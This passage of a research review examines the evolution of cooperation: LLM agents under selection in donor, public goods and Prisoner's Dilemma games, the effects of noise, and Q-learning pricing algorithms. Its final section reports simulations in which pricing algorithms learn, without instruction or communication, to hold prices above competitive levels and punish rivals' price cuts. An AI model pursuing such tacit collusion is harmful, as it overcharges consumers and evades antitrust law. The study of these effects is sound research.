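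Even where the condition $b/c>k$ predicts behaviour correctly, people may not be copying each other. When it holds, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to cover its costs, so people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce a similar pattern. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn without copying their neighbours. With two neighbours and a $b/c$ ratio of 6, it also finds more cooperation on a fixed network than on a shuffled one, but the difference disappears when the ratio is 2. Rand and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that fixed neighbours can help people cooperate, but it only weakly supports the idea that people follow a death-birth rule.

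### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was one of the first studies to put language models under selection. Twelve agents running on the same model play twelve rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one agent in each pair may give away part of its resources, and the other receives twice that amount. The donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. Agents never meet twice, so they can reward generosity only through reputation.

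After each generation, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Selection depends only on rank, so the sixth-richest agent stays and the seventh is removed even if their wealth is nearly equal. The prompt also tells the agents that the best half will survive, so the replacement rule could affect their behaviour before it removes any of them.

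Final resources rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Changing the donation multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter this pattern. However, less cooperation emerged with Claude when agents had only one step of reputation information.

Even Claude failed in two of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources in those runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would be the three most generous one time in ten.

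It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. If a model tends to revise strategies in one direction, donations can drift that way even when survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, random selection, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their twenty agents do arithmetic rather than cooperate, but the same problem applies. New agents, given rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts, replace those that go bankrupt. In a market that fines wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When the program instead removed agents and chose parents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, this second rise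 was not statistically significant, but if real, it is about half as large as the first. Without the control, readers would have attributed all of the improvement to selection.

No direct replication of the donor game with newer models appears to have been published.

### Hundreds of AI assistants

The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues is much larger than these experiments, with 512 Collective or Selfish assistants. The strategies come from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the assistants play one of three games in groups of 4 or 64.

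The first game is the public goods game. In the second, the common-pool game, a player takes either its full share of the stock or half that share. The stock grows back completely if everybody takes half, but it is gone for good if everybody takes a full share at once. The third game is a collective risk dilemma, in which a player either keeps one unit or spends it on preventing a disaster. If at least half the group pays, everyone receives 2, so the group does best when exactly half of the players pay.

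Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each for every game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare efficiency is the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
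| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective risk dilemma is no better than the 4% in the public goods game. The worst outcome in the collective risk dilemma is for the group to fall one payment short, because those payments are wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody ever pays avoids that waste and scores about 24%, so large groups did no better than if all their members had always defected.

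The simulation also selects between models. In groups of 64, Selfish assistants running on GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk dilemma. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, 84% of assistants ran on Gemini, split almost equally between Selfish and Collective. Gemini's strategies do well in this setting even when they are all Selfish, so the 91% welfare depends on the spread of Gemini as well as on Collective assistants.

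### How strong the selection is

With payoffs between 0 and 1, selection is quite weak at $\beta=1$. A user who meets someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher copies them 52.5% of the time, while the more successful user would copy the less successful one 47.5% of the time. At $\beta=4$, these probabilities are about 60% and 40%.

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations at $\beta=0.25$ and $\beta=4$. The table gives the Collective share, followed by welfare efficiency:

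| Game and group size | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% / 71% | 40% / 65% | 18% / 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% / 67% | 18% / 57% | 24% / 56% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61% / 83% | 56% / 91% | 12% / 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% / 19% | 11% / 4% | 4% / 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% / 26% | 9% / 23% | 3% / 24% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% / 24% | 19% / 15% | 6% / 8% |

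Small groups have higher welfare at every selection strength, so the main conclusion holds. The success of Collective assistants in small groups is much less robust. If payoffs had no effect, random copying and mutation would give them an average share of 50%, so their 40% share in the public goods game means that selection was already working weakly against them. In the common-pool game, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 turns their majority into a 12% minority. Welfare still rises slightly, because Selfish assistants running on Gemini grow to 87% of the population and manage the stock well. Stronger selection would therefore seem bad for cooperation in this game to a researcher who counted dispositions, but good to one who measured welfare.

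### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective assistants persist in small groups. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, lists it as one of five mechanisms that can lead natural selection to produce cooperation. A Selfish assistant may beat the Collective ones in its own group, but groups made up only of Collective assistants can do so well that the disposition still spreads. This works only if such groups are common enough. If 40% of assistants are Collective, an assistant's partners are all Collective 6.4% of the time when it has three partners, but practically never when it has 63.

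In a test of how much luck in group assignment matters, each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out lucky groups. The Collective share in groups of four hardly changed, staying at 40% in the public goods game and going from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game.

Willis and colleagues take this as a sign that their results are robust, but it is also evidence against luck as the explanation. At $\beta=1$ the copying probability is almost linear in the payoff gap, so occasional very high scores hardly help a strategy beyond raising its average. Collective assistants must therefore earn nearly as much as Selfish ones on average.

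Random grouping alone cannot achieve this for assistants that always contribute, because in a public goods game with four players, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.5 to the contributor, whoever the other players are. But most of these strategies react to what others do. The most typical Collective strategy from Claude contributes with 25% probability if none of its three opponents contributed in the last round, and with 70% probability if one did. An assistant in a group of four can therefore earn back its contribution by keeping the others cooperating, whereas in a group of 64, one more contributor seldom changes what anyone else does.

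The incentive to contribute also falls as groups grow, because the multiplier stays at 2. A contributor in a group of 64 gets back only about 3% of the unit it contributes. Raising the multiplier to 32 in these groups would restore the return to one half and show how much of the collapse comes from group size itself.

Part of the effect occurs without replacement. Willis and colleagues also tested fixed mixtures of strategies from a single model. Even a group of only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just 50% welfare in the common-pool game with 64 players. In the collective risk dilemma, welfare fell faster in larger groups once Selfish strategies were in the majority.

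### Small Moran populations and large imitating ones

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the 2025 method of Willis and colleagues to newer models. Populations of twelve again mostly became cooperative when they started with equal numbers of each disposition and no agent made mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this result is in tension with the 512-user study and leaves open whether the replacement rule or population size explains the difference.

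Neither update rule seems likely to be the main reason the results differ. Both studies use well-mixed populations, where both rules tend to spread whatever earns more on average, though not equally strongly. In the Moran process, an agent that averages 3 points per round is 1.5 times as likely to reproduce as one that averages 2. If those payoffs were rescaled from a range of 0 to 5 to a range of 0 to 1, pairwise imitation at $\beta=1$ would favour the better agent by a factor of only 1.22. Stronger selection amplifies any advantage or disadvantage cooperators already have, so it can exaggerate a difference between two games but is unlikely to create one.

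Agents that always cooperate do, if anything, slightly worse relative to defectors in a small population than in a large one. A defector can benefit from every cooperator, but a cooperator can benefit only from the others. In a well-mixed population of $N$, cooperators therefore earn $c+b/(N-1)$ less than defectors on average. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the gap is 1.27 in a population of 12 and 1.01 in a population of 512. Chance affects outcomes more in small populations, but it doesn't systematically favor cooperators.

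The differences between the games are a better explanation. The Moran studies use matches of 1,000 rounds between two players, who can respond directly to each other's moves. In the 512-user study, assistants play 20 rounds and see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot single out a defector.

The Moran populations also start out more cooperative than they are labelled. In a balanced population, a third of the agents are "neutral", but the neutral strategies in the 2025 study behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones, so about two thirds of the population cooperates from the start.

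*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) combines pairwise imitation with a population of only eight. Its agents share restaurant bills and can punish anyone who orders the expensive meal. Cooperation spreads, which shows that pairwise imitation need not produce selfish populations. But this is only a partial check, because the design leaves little room for any other result. Three of the four strategies always cooperate, and agents using the fourth cooperate permanently once someone has punished them.

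Rerunning the strategies from the 512-user study under different conditions could settle most of this. They are stored programs that take the number of players and the multiplier as inputs, and the original simulations ran in a few hours. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, the public goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the same strategies could play in pairs and in fours, under the Moran process and pairwise imitation, in populations of 12 and 512, with and without mutation. Runs with $\beta=0$ would show what happens without selection. If the games are the main cause, cooperation should fall as groups grow, and should change much less when only the replacement rule or the population size changes.

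## Errors in actions, payoffs and imitation

Selection strength determines how much a payoff gap matters, but the gap can be partly accidental. Agents make mistakes, rewards vary by luck, and users sometimes switch to a worse assistant for no good reason. A simulation's "noise" setting may refer to any of these, although they act at different points in the simulation loop and can have opposite effects.

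Action noise occurs first and changes the move itself, so the other agents respond to the mistaken move. Payoff noise occurs after the moves, when the program calculates the rewards, and imitation noise occurs last, when agents decide whom to copy. Action noise can set off a run of defections between players who react to each other's moves, but payoff noise can do so only if the players react to their payoffs, as in win-stay, lose-shift.

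### Tit-for-tat and its repairs

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes always cooperate and score 3 per round. Suppose instead that each move has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, independently of the others. A player then cooperates either because the other cooperated last time and no flip happened, or because the other defected and a flip did happen. If $x_t$ is the chance of cooperation in round $t$, then

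$$x_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)\,x_t+\varepsilon\,(1-x_t)$$

This stays constant only when $x_t$ is one half, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so the average payoff is $(3+0+5+1)/4=2.25$.

When players sometimes make the wrong move by mistake, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players falls toward 50%, and the error rate affects only how fast it falls. With 1% errors, they cooperate on about 91% of moves over a 20-round match, but on only 52% over 1,000 rounds. A researcher who ran only short matches could conclude that tit-for-tat copes well with rare mistakes.

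*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies. The first is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. The second is contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without defecting in return. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov.

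Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift both repair a single mistake in two rounds. After player A defects by accident, a contrite A cooperates while B retaliates, and then both cooperate. Two win-stay, lose-shift players go through one round of mutual defection instead. The long-run results when each strategy plays a copy of itself follow from the same kind of calculation as above. The last column gives the payoff of a player who always tries to defect against the strategy:

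| Strategy | Cooperation, 1% errors | Cooperation, 10% errors | Payoff, 1% errors | Payoff, 10% errors | Defector's payoff, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Generous (forgives 30% of defections) | 97% | 77% | 2.97 | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| Contrite | 98% | 83% | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1.07 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 76% | 2.95 | 2.60 | 2.99 |

Generosity repairs most of the damage, but a defector earns about twice as much against a generous strategy as against plain tit-for-tat. Timmermans (2021) describes the same trade-off more generally in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*. The strategies that do best against copies of themselves under noise tend to be the most forgiving, which makes them easier to exploit.

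Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. One likely reason for the difference is that a contrite player can correct only its own mistakes when it meets a plain tit-for-tat player. If the partner defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, and the two keep retaliating against each other. A generous player can end the retaliation regardless of who made the mistake.

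Contrition also requires both players to agree on who made the mistake. If B misreads A's cooperative move as a defection, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A. Each then considers its own retaliation justified, so they keep retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do after a mistake. Contrition will therefore look more effective in a simulation where errors change players' moves than in one where errors change what players observe.

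Wu and Axelrod also concluded that Pavlov, another name for win-stay, lose-shift, "is not robust". The table shows part of the reason under the usual payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates about every other round against a constant defector, who then earns 2.99, slightly more than the 2.95 that win-stay, lose-shift players earn with each other, so defectors can spread among them. But the usual payoffs are a borderline case. If cooperating gave the other player a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, as it can in the model of Park and colleagues, a defector would earn only about 1.5 per round against win-stay, lose-shift, while win-stay, lose-shift players would earn almost 2 with each other. Whether this repair works can thus depend on a payoff choice that a modeller might consider routine.

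### Random payoffs and the strength of selection

Payoffs are often noisy even when nobody adds noise. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (2007), Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco gave each agent a random number of interactions, so two agents with the same strategy could earn different amounts. They found that this acts like weaker selection. "Temperature", a term borrowed from physics, here means how random the copying is, and corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the copying formula. Their earlier paper, *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006), uses that formula to cover everything from purely random copying to always copying whoever did better.

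Suppose that agent $j$ really earns 0.1 more than agent $i$, and that $\beta=10$. Agent $i$ then copies $j$ with probability 73%. Now suppose that a coin flip for each agent raises or lowers its observed payoff by 0.5. Half the time, both payoffs shift in the same direction and the gap stays at 0.1. A quarter of the time, $j$ appears to be 1.1 ahead and $i$ almost certainly copies it. In the remaining quarter, $j$ appears to be 0.9 behind and $i$ almost never copies it. On average, $i$ copies $j$ 62% of the time, which is what a $\beta$ of about 4.7 would give without noise.

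Payoff noise makes little difference when copying is already close to random. At $\beta=1$, the same coin flips lower the probability only from 52.5% to 52.2%.

In a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, payoff noise of this kind therefore slows the cooperators' decline but does not reverse it.

The equivalence with weaker selection is not always exact. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) cites a model by Christian Hilbe in which agents interact and reproduce in random groups of fixed size. The usual equation for how strategies spread still applies in that model, but with slightly different payoffs. The paper's own agents compare the payoffs they received, typically from a single interaction each, so its results do not depend on giving agents an accurate average payoff.

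### Noise among neighbours

When agents interact only with their neighbours, payoff noise can increase cooperation as well as slow selection. In simulations that Matjaž Perc published in 2006, agents on a grid almost always copied a neighbour who had done better, and each payoff included a random amount between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperation was highest at intermediate values of $\sigma$. Physicists compare this peak to resonance.

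*Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) offers an explanation for games in which defecting is only slightly tempting. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while exploiting a cooperator gives $1+r$ and being exploited gives $-r$, where $r$ is small. The two payoff gaps that favour defectors are then $r$, while the gap that favours pairs of cooperators over pairs of defectors is 1. Moderate noise often reverses the small gaps but rarely the large one.

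When $r=0.05$ and each payoff has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise reverses each of the small gaps in about 45% of comparisons but makes mutual defection look better than mutual cooperation in only about 1%. With a standard deviation of 3, the second figure is 41%, so the noise also hides most of the advantage of mutual cooperation. This argument is based on payoffs from single games, whereas agents on a grid usually compare totals from several neighbours. It explains why cooperation should rise and then fall as noise increases, but not at what noise level cooperation peaks.

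Payoff noise can increase or reduce cooperation in spatial games. In a public goods game on a network, moderate noise can increase cooperation when the multiplier on contributions is low. When the multiplier is high, the same noise can reduce cooperation by allowing defectors to break up clusters of cooperators that have already formed.

Mistaken moves can also increase cooperation when agents interact with their neighbours. In *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect*, Tanimoto (2016) added noise to agents' moves in one version of the game and to their payoffs in another. Both kinds of noise could raise cooperation significantly. In a spatial model where agents simply copy successful neighbours, a mistake does not provoke retaliation, and it may even disturb a boundary where cooperators had stopped spreading.

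The shape of the network determines whether imitation noise helps cooperation. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki's *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* used essentially the same payoffs as Nowak and May, where mutual cooperation yields 1 and exploiting a cooperator yields $b$. Agents had four neighbours and updated one at a time, using the copying formula with noise level $K=1/\beta$. For each $K$, the researchers looked for the highest $b$ at which cooperators could survive.

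On an ordinary square grid, this limit was highest at a $K$ of about 0.32. At that value, an agent has a 96% chance of copying a neighbour who scored one point more and a 4% chance of copying one who scored one point less. As $K$ approached zero or became very large, the limit fell towards 1, the lowest value of $b$ at which defecting is tempting. For some fixed values of $b$, increasing the noise $K$ from zero therefore takes the grid from all defectors to a mixture of cooperators and defectors, then back to all defectors.

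The result was different on a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Agents there also have four neighbours, but cooperators survived up to $b=3/2$ without imitation noise, and any added noise lowered that limit. Szabó and colleagues report similar preliminary results for a square grid with eight neighbours. If these hold, increasing the number of neighbours on a square grid from four to eight makes a little imitation noise harmful to cooperation instead of helpful.

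Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki explain in *Cooperation in noisy case* how triangles help cooperation spread. In their example, three cooperators form a triangle surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator scores 2, and each defector next to one of them scores $b$. One of these defectors soon copies its more successful neighbour. The new cooperator scores only 1 and could easily switch back. But it shares a second triangle with one of the original cooperators, who now scores 3, and another defector, who now scores $2b$. If $b$ is below $3/2$, this defector will probably copy the original cooperator, making the second triangle all cooperators. The process can then repeat.

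Noise interferes with this growth by breaking up stable triangles. In networks without triangles, some noise helps cooperators because they depend on agents occasionally copying a less successful cooperating neighbour. On random networks with four links per agent and practically no triangles, Vukov and colleagues found that a noise level $K$ of about 0.37 was best for cooperation.

The noise level also affects which network seems best for cooperation. At low noise, cooperators survived up to the highest $b$ on a random network of triangles that touch at their corners. Above a $K$ of about 0.4, they did so on the random network without triangles. A ranking of networks at one noise level could therefore be reversed at another.

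Vukov and colleagues describe $K$ as covering fluctuating payoffs, mistaken decisions and individual experimentation together. This is convenient for modelling uncertainty in general, but less useful to someone deciding whether to make an agent's rewards more predictable or its choices more consistent.

### When the noise level can evolve

Researchers usually give every agent the same fixed noise level, but noise could instead be a trait that varies between agents. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) lets imitation noise evolve among neighbours. The level that survives is close to the one that produces the most cooperation.

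Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied the same question in a well-mixed population whose agents do not copy each other. Occasionally, an agent compares its payoff with what the other move would have earned against the same opponent, and switches with a probability given by the usual formula. A lower $\beta$ again means noisier decisions.

If the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for exploiting and −0.5 for being exploited, the equations give 27% cooperation at $\beta=2$ and 8% at $\beta=5$, where a higher $\beta$ means less noise. Noise raises cooperation here only because it makes choices more random, which moves the cooperation rate towards 50%. In a stag hunt where cooperation is the safer choice on balance, noise lowers cooperation, because players with very little noise almost always cooperate. Neither result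 is evidence about clusters or reciprocity, so a researcher who sees cooperation change with noise should first check whether it has merely moved towards 50%.

When Couto and colleagues let learners' precision, $\beta$, evolve, it kept rising in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the more precise learner defects more often and earns more. In many snowdrift games, it settled at a finite value. A player who digs while the other sits in the car might lose only 0.1 by stopping. When it reconsiders, it stops 45% of the time at $\beta=2$ but only 17% of the time at $\beta=16$. Stopping leaves the road blocked and may push the other driver to dig, so the less precise player is harder to exploit. In this example, it earned more than its more precise opponent.

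### Language models' strategies with mistaken moves

The best evidence on noise and LLM-written strategies comes from the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues and its 2026 extension by Zúñiga Bolívar, both of which concern action noise. The models wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral ones for each prompt style. The default prompt described the game directly, the second style also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

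Willis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. With default prompts and no noise, each model's cooperative strategies earned almost 3 points per round against each other. With noise, ChatGPT-4o's earned 2.62, about as much as win-stay, lose-shift would, while Claude's earned 2.07, less than plain tit-for-tat's 2.25. This may be partly because Claude's strategies often compared their running total with the opponent's, and random errors make the totals drift apart even when both players are trying to cooperate. When the prompt disguised the game, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.51 with noise, perhaps because accidents are easier to imagine in a negotiation than in an abstract game.

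Each study then ran Moran processes with twelve agents. Some populations started with equal numbers of each disposition, and others with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and Zúñiga Bolívar 500 times. With default prompts, the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents was:

| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
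|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

If payoffs had no effect, each of the twelve original agents would be equally likely to have its disposition spread to everybody, so aggression would win 8 times out of 12, or about 67% of the time. All the noisy results in the table are below that, including Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which rose from 12% to 60%. Noise seems mainly to have erased most of the advantage that let a cooperative minority win, without giving aggressive agents an advantage of their own.

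The other prompt styles support this reading. The four newer models and three prompt styles give twelve combinations. In the six where aggressive majorities won less than 40% of the time without noise, adding noise raised that percentage by 27 to 48 points. In the other six, where cooperative agents had less of an advantage to lose, it rose by only 3 to 20 points.

Willis and colleagues instead propose that noise masks aggression. With noise, a player can't be sure that a partner's sudden defection was deliberate, so retaliation is harder to justify and aggressive players can get away with more.

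The payoffs partly support both explanations. With default prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies lost 0.92 points per round against each other when noise was added, while its aggressive strategies gained only 0.03 against cooperative ones. The figures for ChatGPT-4o were 0.38 and 0.08. Most of the change therefore came from cooperators doing worse together. When the prompt disguised the game, however, ChatGPT-4o's results were consistent with masking, since its aggressive strategies gained 0.24 against cooperative ones and its cooperative strategies lost only 0.08 against each other.

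Noise can also give aggression a real advantage. Populations of Gemini 2.5 Flash strategies that started with an aggressive majority ended entirely aggressive in 77% and 73% of noisy runs with the two other prompt styles. Both figures exceed 67% by more than sampling error would readily explain.

ChatGPT-4o's result moved the other way, from 66% to 59%. With 100 runs per condition, a 7-point difference can easily arise by chance. It may still be real, because noise changed which strategy did best against an aggressive opponent. Aggressive and cooperative strategies earned 1.81 and 1.55 respectively against that opponent without noise, and 1.52 and 1.69 with it. The noiseless result was also already almost exactly what chance would give, so there was no cooperative advantage for noise to remove.

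Whether newer models cope better with noise depends on which endings one counts. Zúñiga Bolívar found that, from an equal start, noise reduced all-cooperative endings by an average of about 6 points across prompt styles for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between the models was not statistically significant. But all-aggressive endings rose by an average of 17 points for the newer model and 12 for the older one, which suggests that the newer model copes worse. The second measure is arguably better, because neutral and cooperative strategies are so alike that a shift between them hardly matters.

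Both studies compare no errors with 10% errors, so they cannot show whether cooperation would survive at 1%. The 500 runs reduce the effect of the Moran process's randomness on the results, but they all draw on a single set of strategies per model and prompt style. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions separate "noise-aware" sets of strategies. If the models wrote new strategies for the noisy games, the comparison changes both the error rate and the strategies. Running the strategies written for noiseless games with flipped moves would separate the two effects.

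Another way to test how noise affects cooperation would be to strengthen selection, which makes payoffs matter more. If noise only shrinks the gap between cooperative and aggressive agents, stronger selection should restore many of the cooperative endings. If noise gives aggressive agents an advantage, stronger selection should make aggressive endings even more common.

There is much less evidence on payoff noise among LLM agents. The closest test in these population studies increased the number of games per assistant from 4 to 16 in the 512-user simulation, which hardly affected the share of Collective assistants. But it used strategies that the models had already written, and a selection strength ($\beta=1$) at which payoff noise can have little effect. Repeating it at $\beta=4$ would be more informative, and so would adding random variation to the rewards of agents that choose each move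 themselves. Such an agent could mistake an unlucky payoff for a sign that its partner had defected, especially if its prompt includes scores but not moves.

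## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Some pricing software learns by trial and error, and economists worry that two such programs could learn to keep prices high without being instructed to and without communicating. Antitrust law would have trouble addressing this behavior because it mostly targets agreements between competitors.

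Almost all the evidence that this can happen comes from simulations. The results depend on how the algorithms learn, when they can change their prices, and what they can see of each other's prices.

### Two firms and a table of estimates

In the model that Calvano and colleagues use, two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

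$$D_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

where $a$ is the quality of the products, $\mu$ is how different they seem to customers, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying neither. With $a=2$ and $\mu=0.25$, the one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. The profits have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma:

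| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The usual outcome measure is the collusion index, which rescales the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ so that the competitive profit $\pi^N$ becomes 0 and the joint monopoly profit $\pi^M$ becomes 1:

$$\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

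An average profit of 0.32 gives an index of about 0.85. The algorithms in this model choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Two programs choosing at random would score about 0.5, because most of these prices are above the competitive one. A positive index alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

Each firm sets its price with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a cell for every combination of a situation, called the state, and an action. In the main version, the state is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the previous period. With 15 prices there are 225 states, and so 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the total profit, now and later, from charging price $p$ in state $s$. After charging $p$, earning $\pi$ and arriving in a new state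 $s'$, the algorithm changes the estimate to

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results override old ones, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose $\alpha=0.15$, $\delta=0.95$ and the old estimate is 6. If the firm earns 0.34 and its best estimate in the new state is 6.5, the estimate rises to about 6.08. This is chosen-action learning because all other cells stay unchanged.

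The algorithm explores by picking a price at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ shrink over time as $e^{-\beta t}$. In the setting they study most closely, $\beta$ is 0.000004, so the algorithms still pick prices at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

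### A price cut and the response to it

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all combinations, and 0.85 in the setting they examined in detail. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

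They then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and let both continue with the strategies they had learned. The other algorithm cut its price too, and after a short price war both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Where both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small, and the firm that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

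This punishment may partly be ordinary competition. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher money from a price cut that is the most profitable reply. When both firms charge 1.78, a firm would gain the most in one period by cutting its price to about 1.61. According to the demand formula, its rival's best one-period reply is then about 1.53, almost exactly the price the algorithms chose.

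The prices before and after the low price are therefore more informative than the low price itself. Two firms that always made the best immediate reply would keep undercutting each other down to about 1.47 and stay there. These algorithms raise their prices again, and they don't undercut each other until someone forces a cut, even though undercutting would bring an immediate gain. When the forced cut is small, both algorithms also drop their prices below it, which Calvano and colleagues say would be hard to explain if the system were only returning to its resting point.

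*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports that Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin showed that Q-learning algorithms punish price rises as well as price cuts, even when the algorithms have learned prices below the competitive level. This makes the interpretation less certain, because some of the response may be a reaction to any unfamiliar pair of prices.

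### High prices without punishment

Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms support with rewards and punishments. The threat that a rival will punish a price cut makes it in each firm's interest to keep its price high. Without that threat, a firm that charges a high price is making a mistake, because it could earn more by undercutting its rival.

The distinction matters in practice because mistakes can be temporary. If prices are high because of a mistake, a firm could switch to a better algorithm, which would undercut the rival and bring prices down. But if the rival's algorithm punishes price cuts, the better algorithm would keep its own price high. In the closely studied setting of Calvano and colleagues, both algorithms were playing a best reply to each other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%, so a smarter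 opponent would have had little to exploit.

High prices alone can be misleading evidence of collusion. In an early study from 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce, and found that they produced less than in the competitive equilibrium, which raises prices. The firms restricted output even more when they had no memory and cared only about current profit. Such firms cannot punish a rival and have no reason to fear punishment, so their high prices seem to come from a failure to learn.

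Calvano and colleagues ran similar checks on their own model. When the algorithms had no memory, profits were only slightly higher than the limited choice of prices alone would produce (an index of about 0.12, from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one). Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, but the index rose slightly at even lower discount factors. They attribute this rise to the discount factor also changing how quickly the algorithm learns.

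### How learners without memory return to high prices

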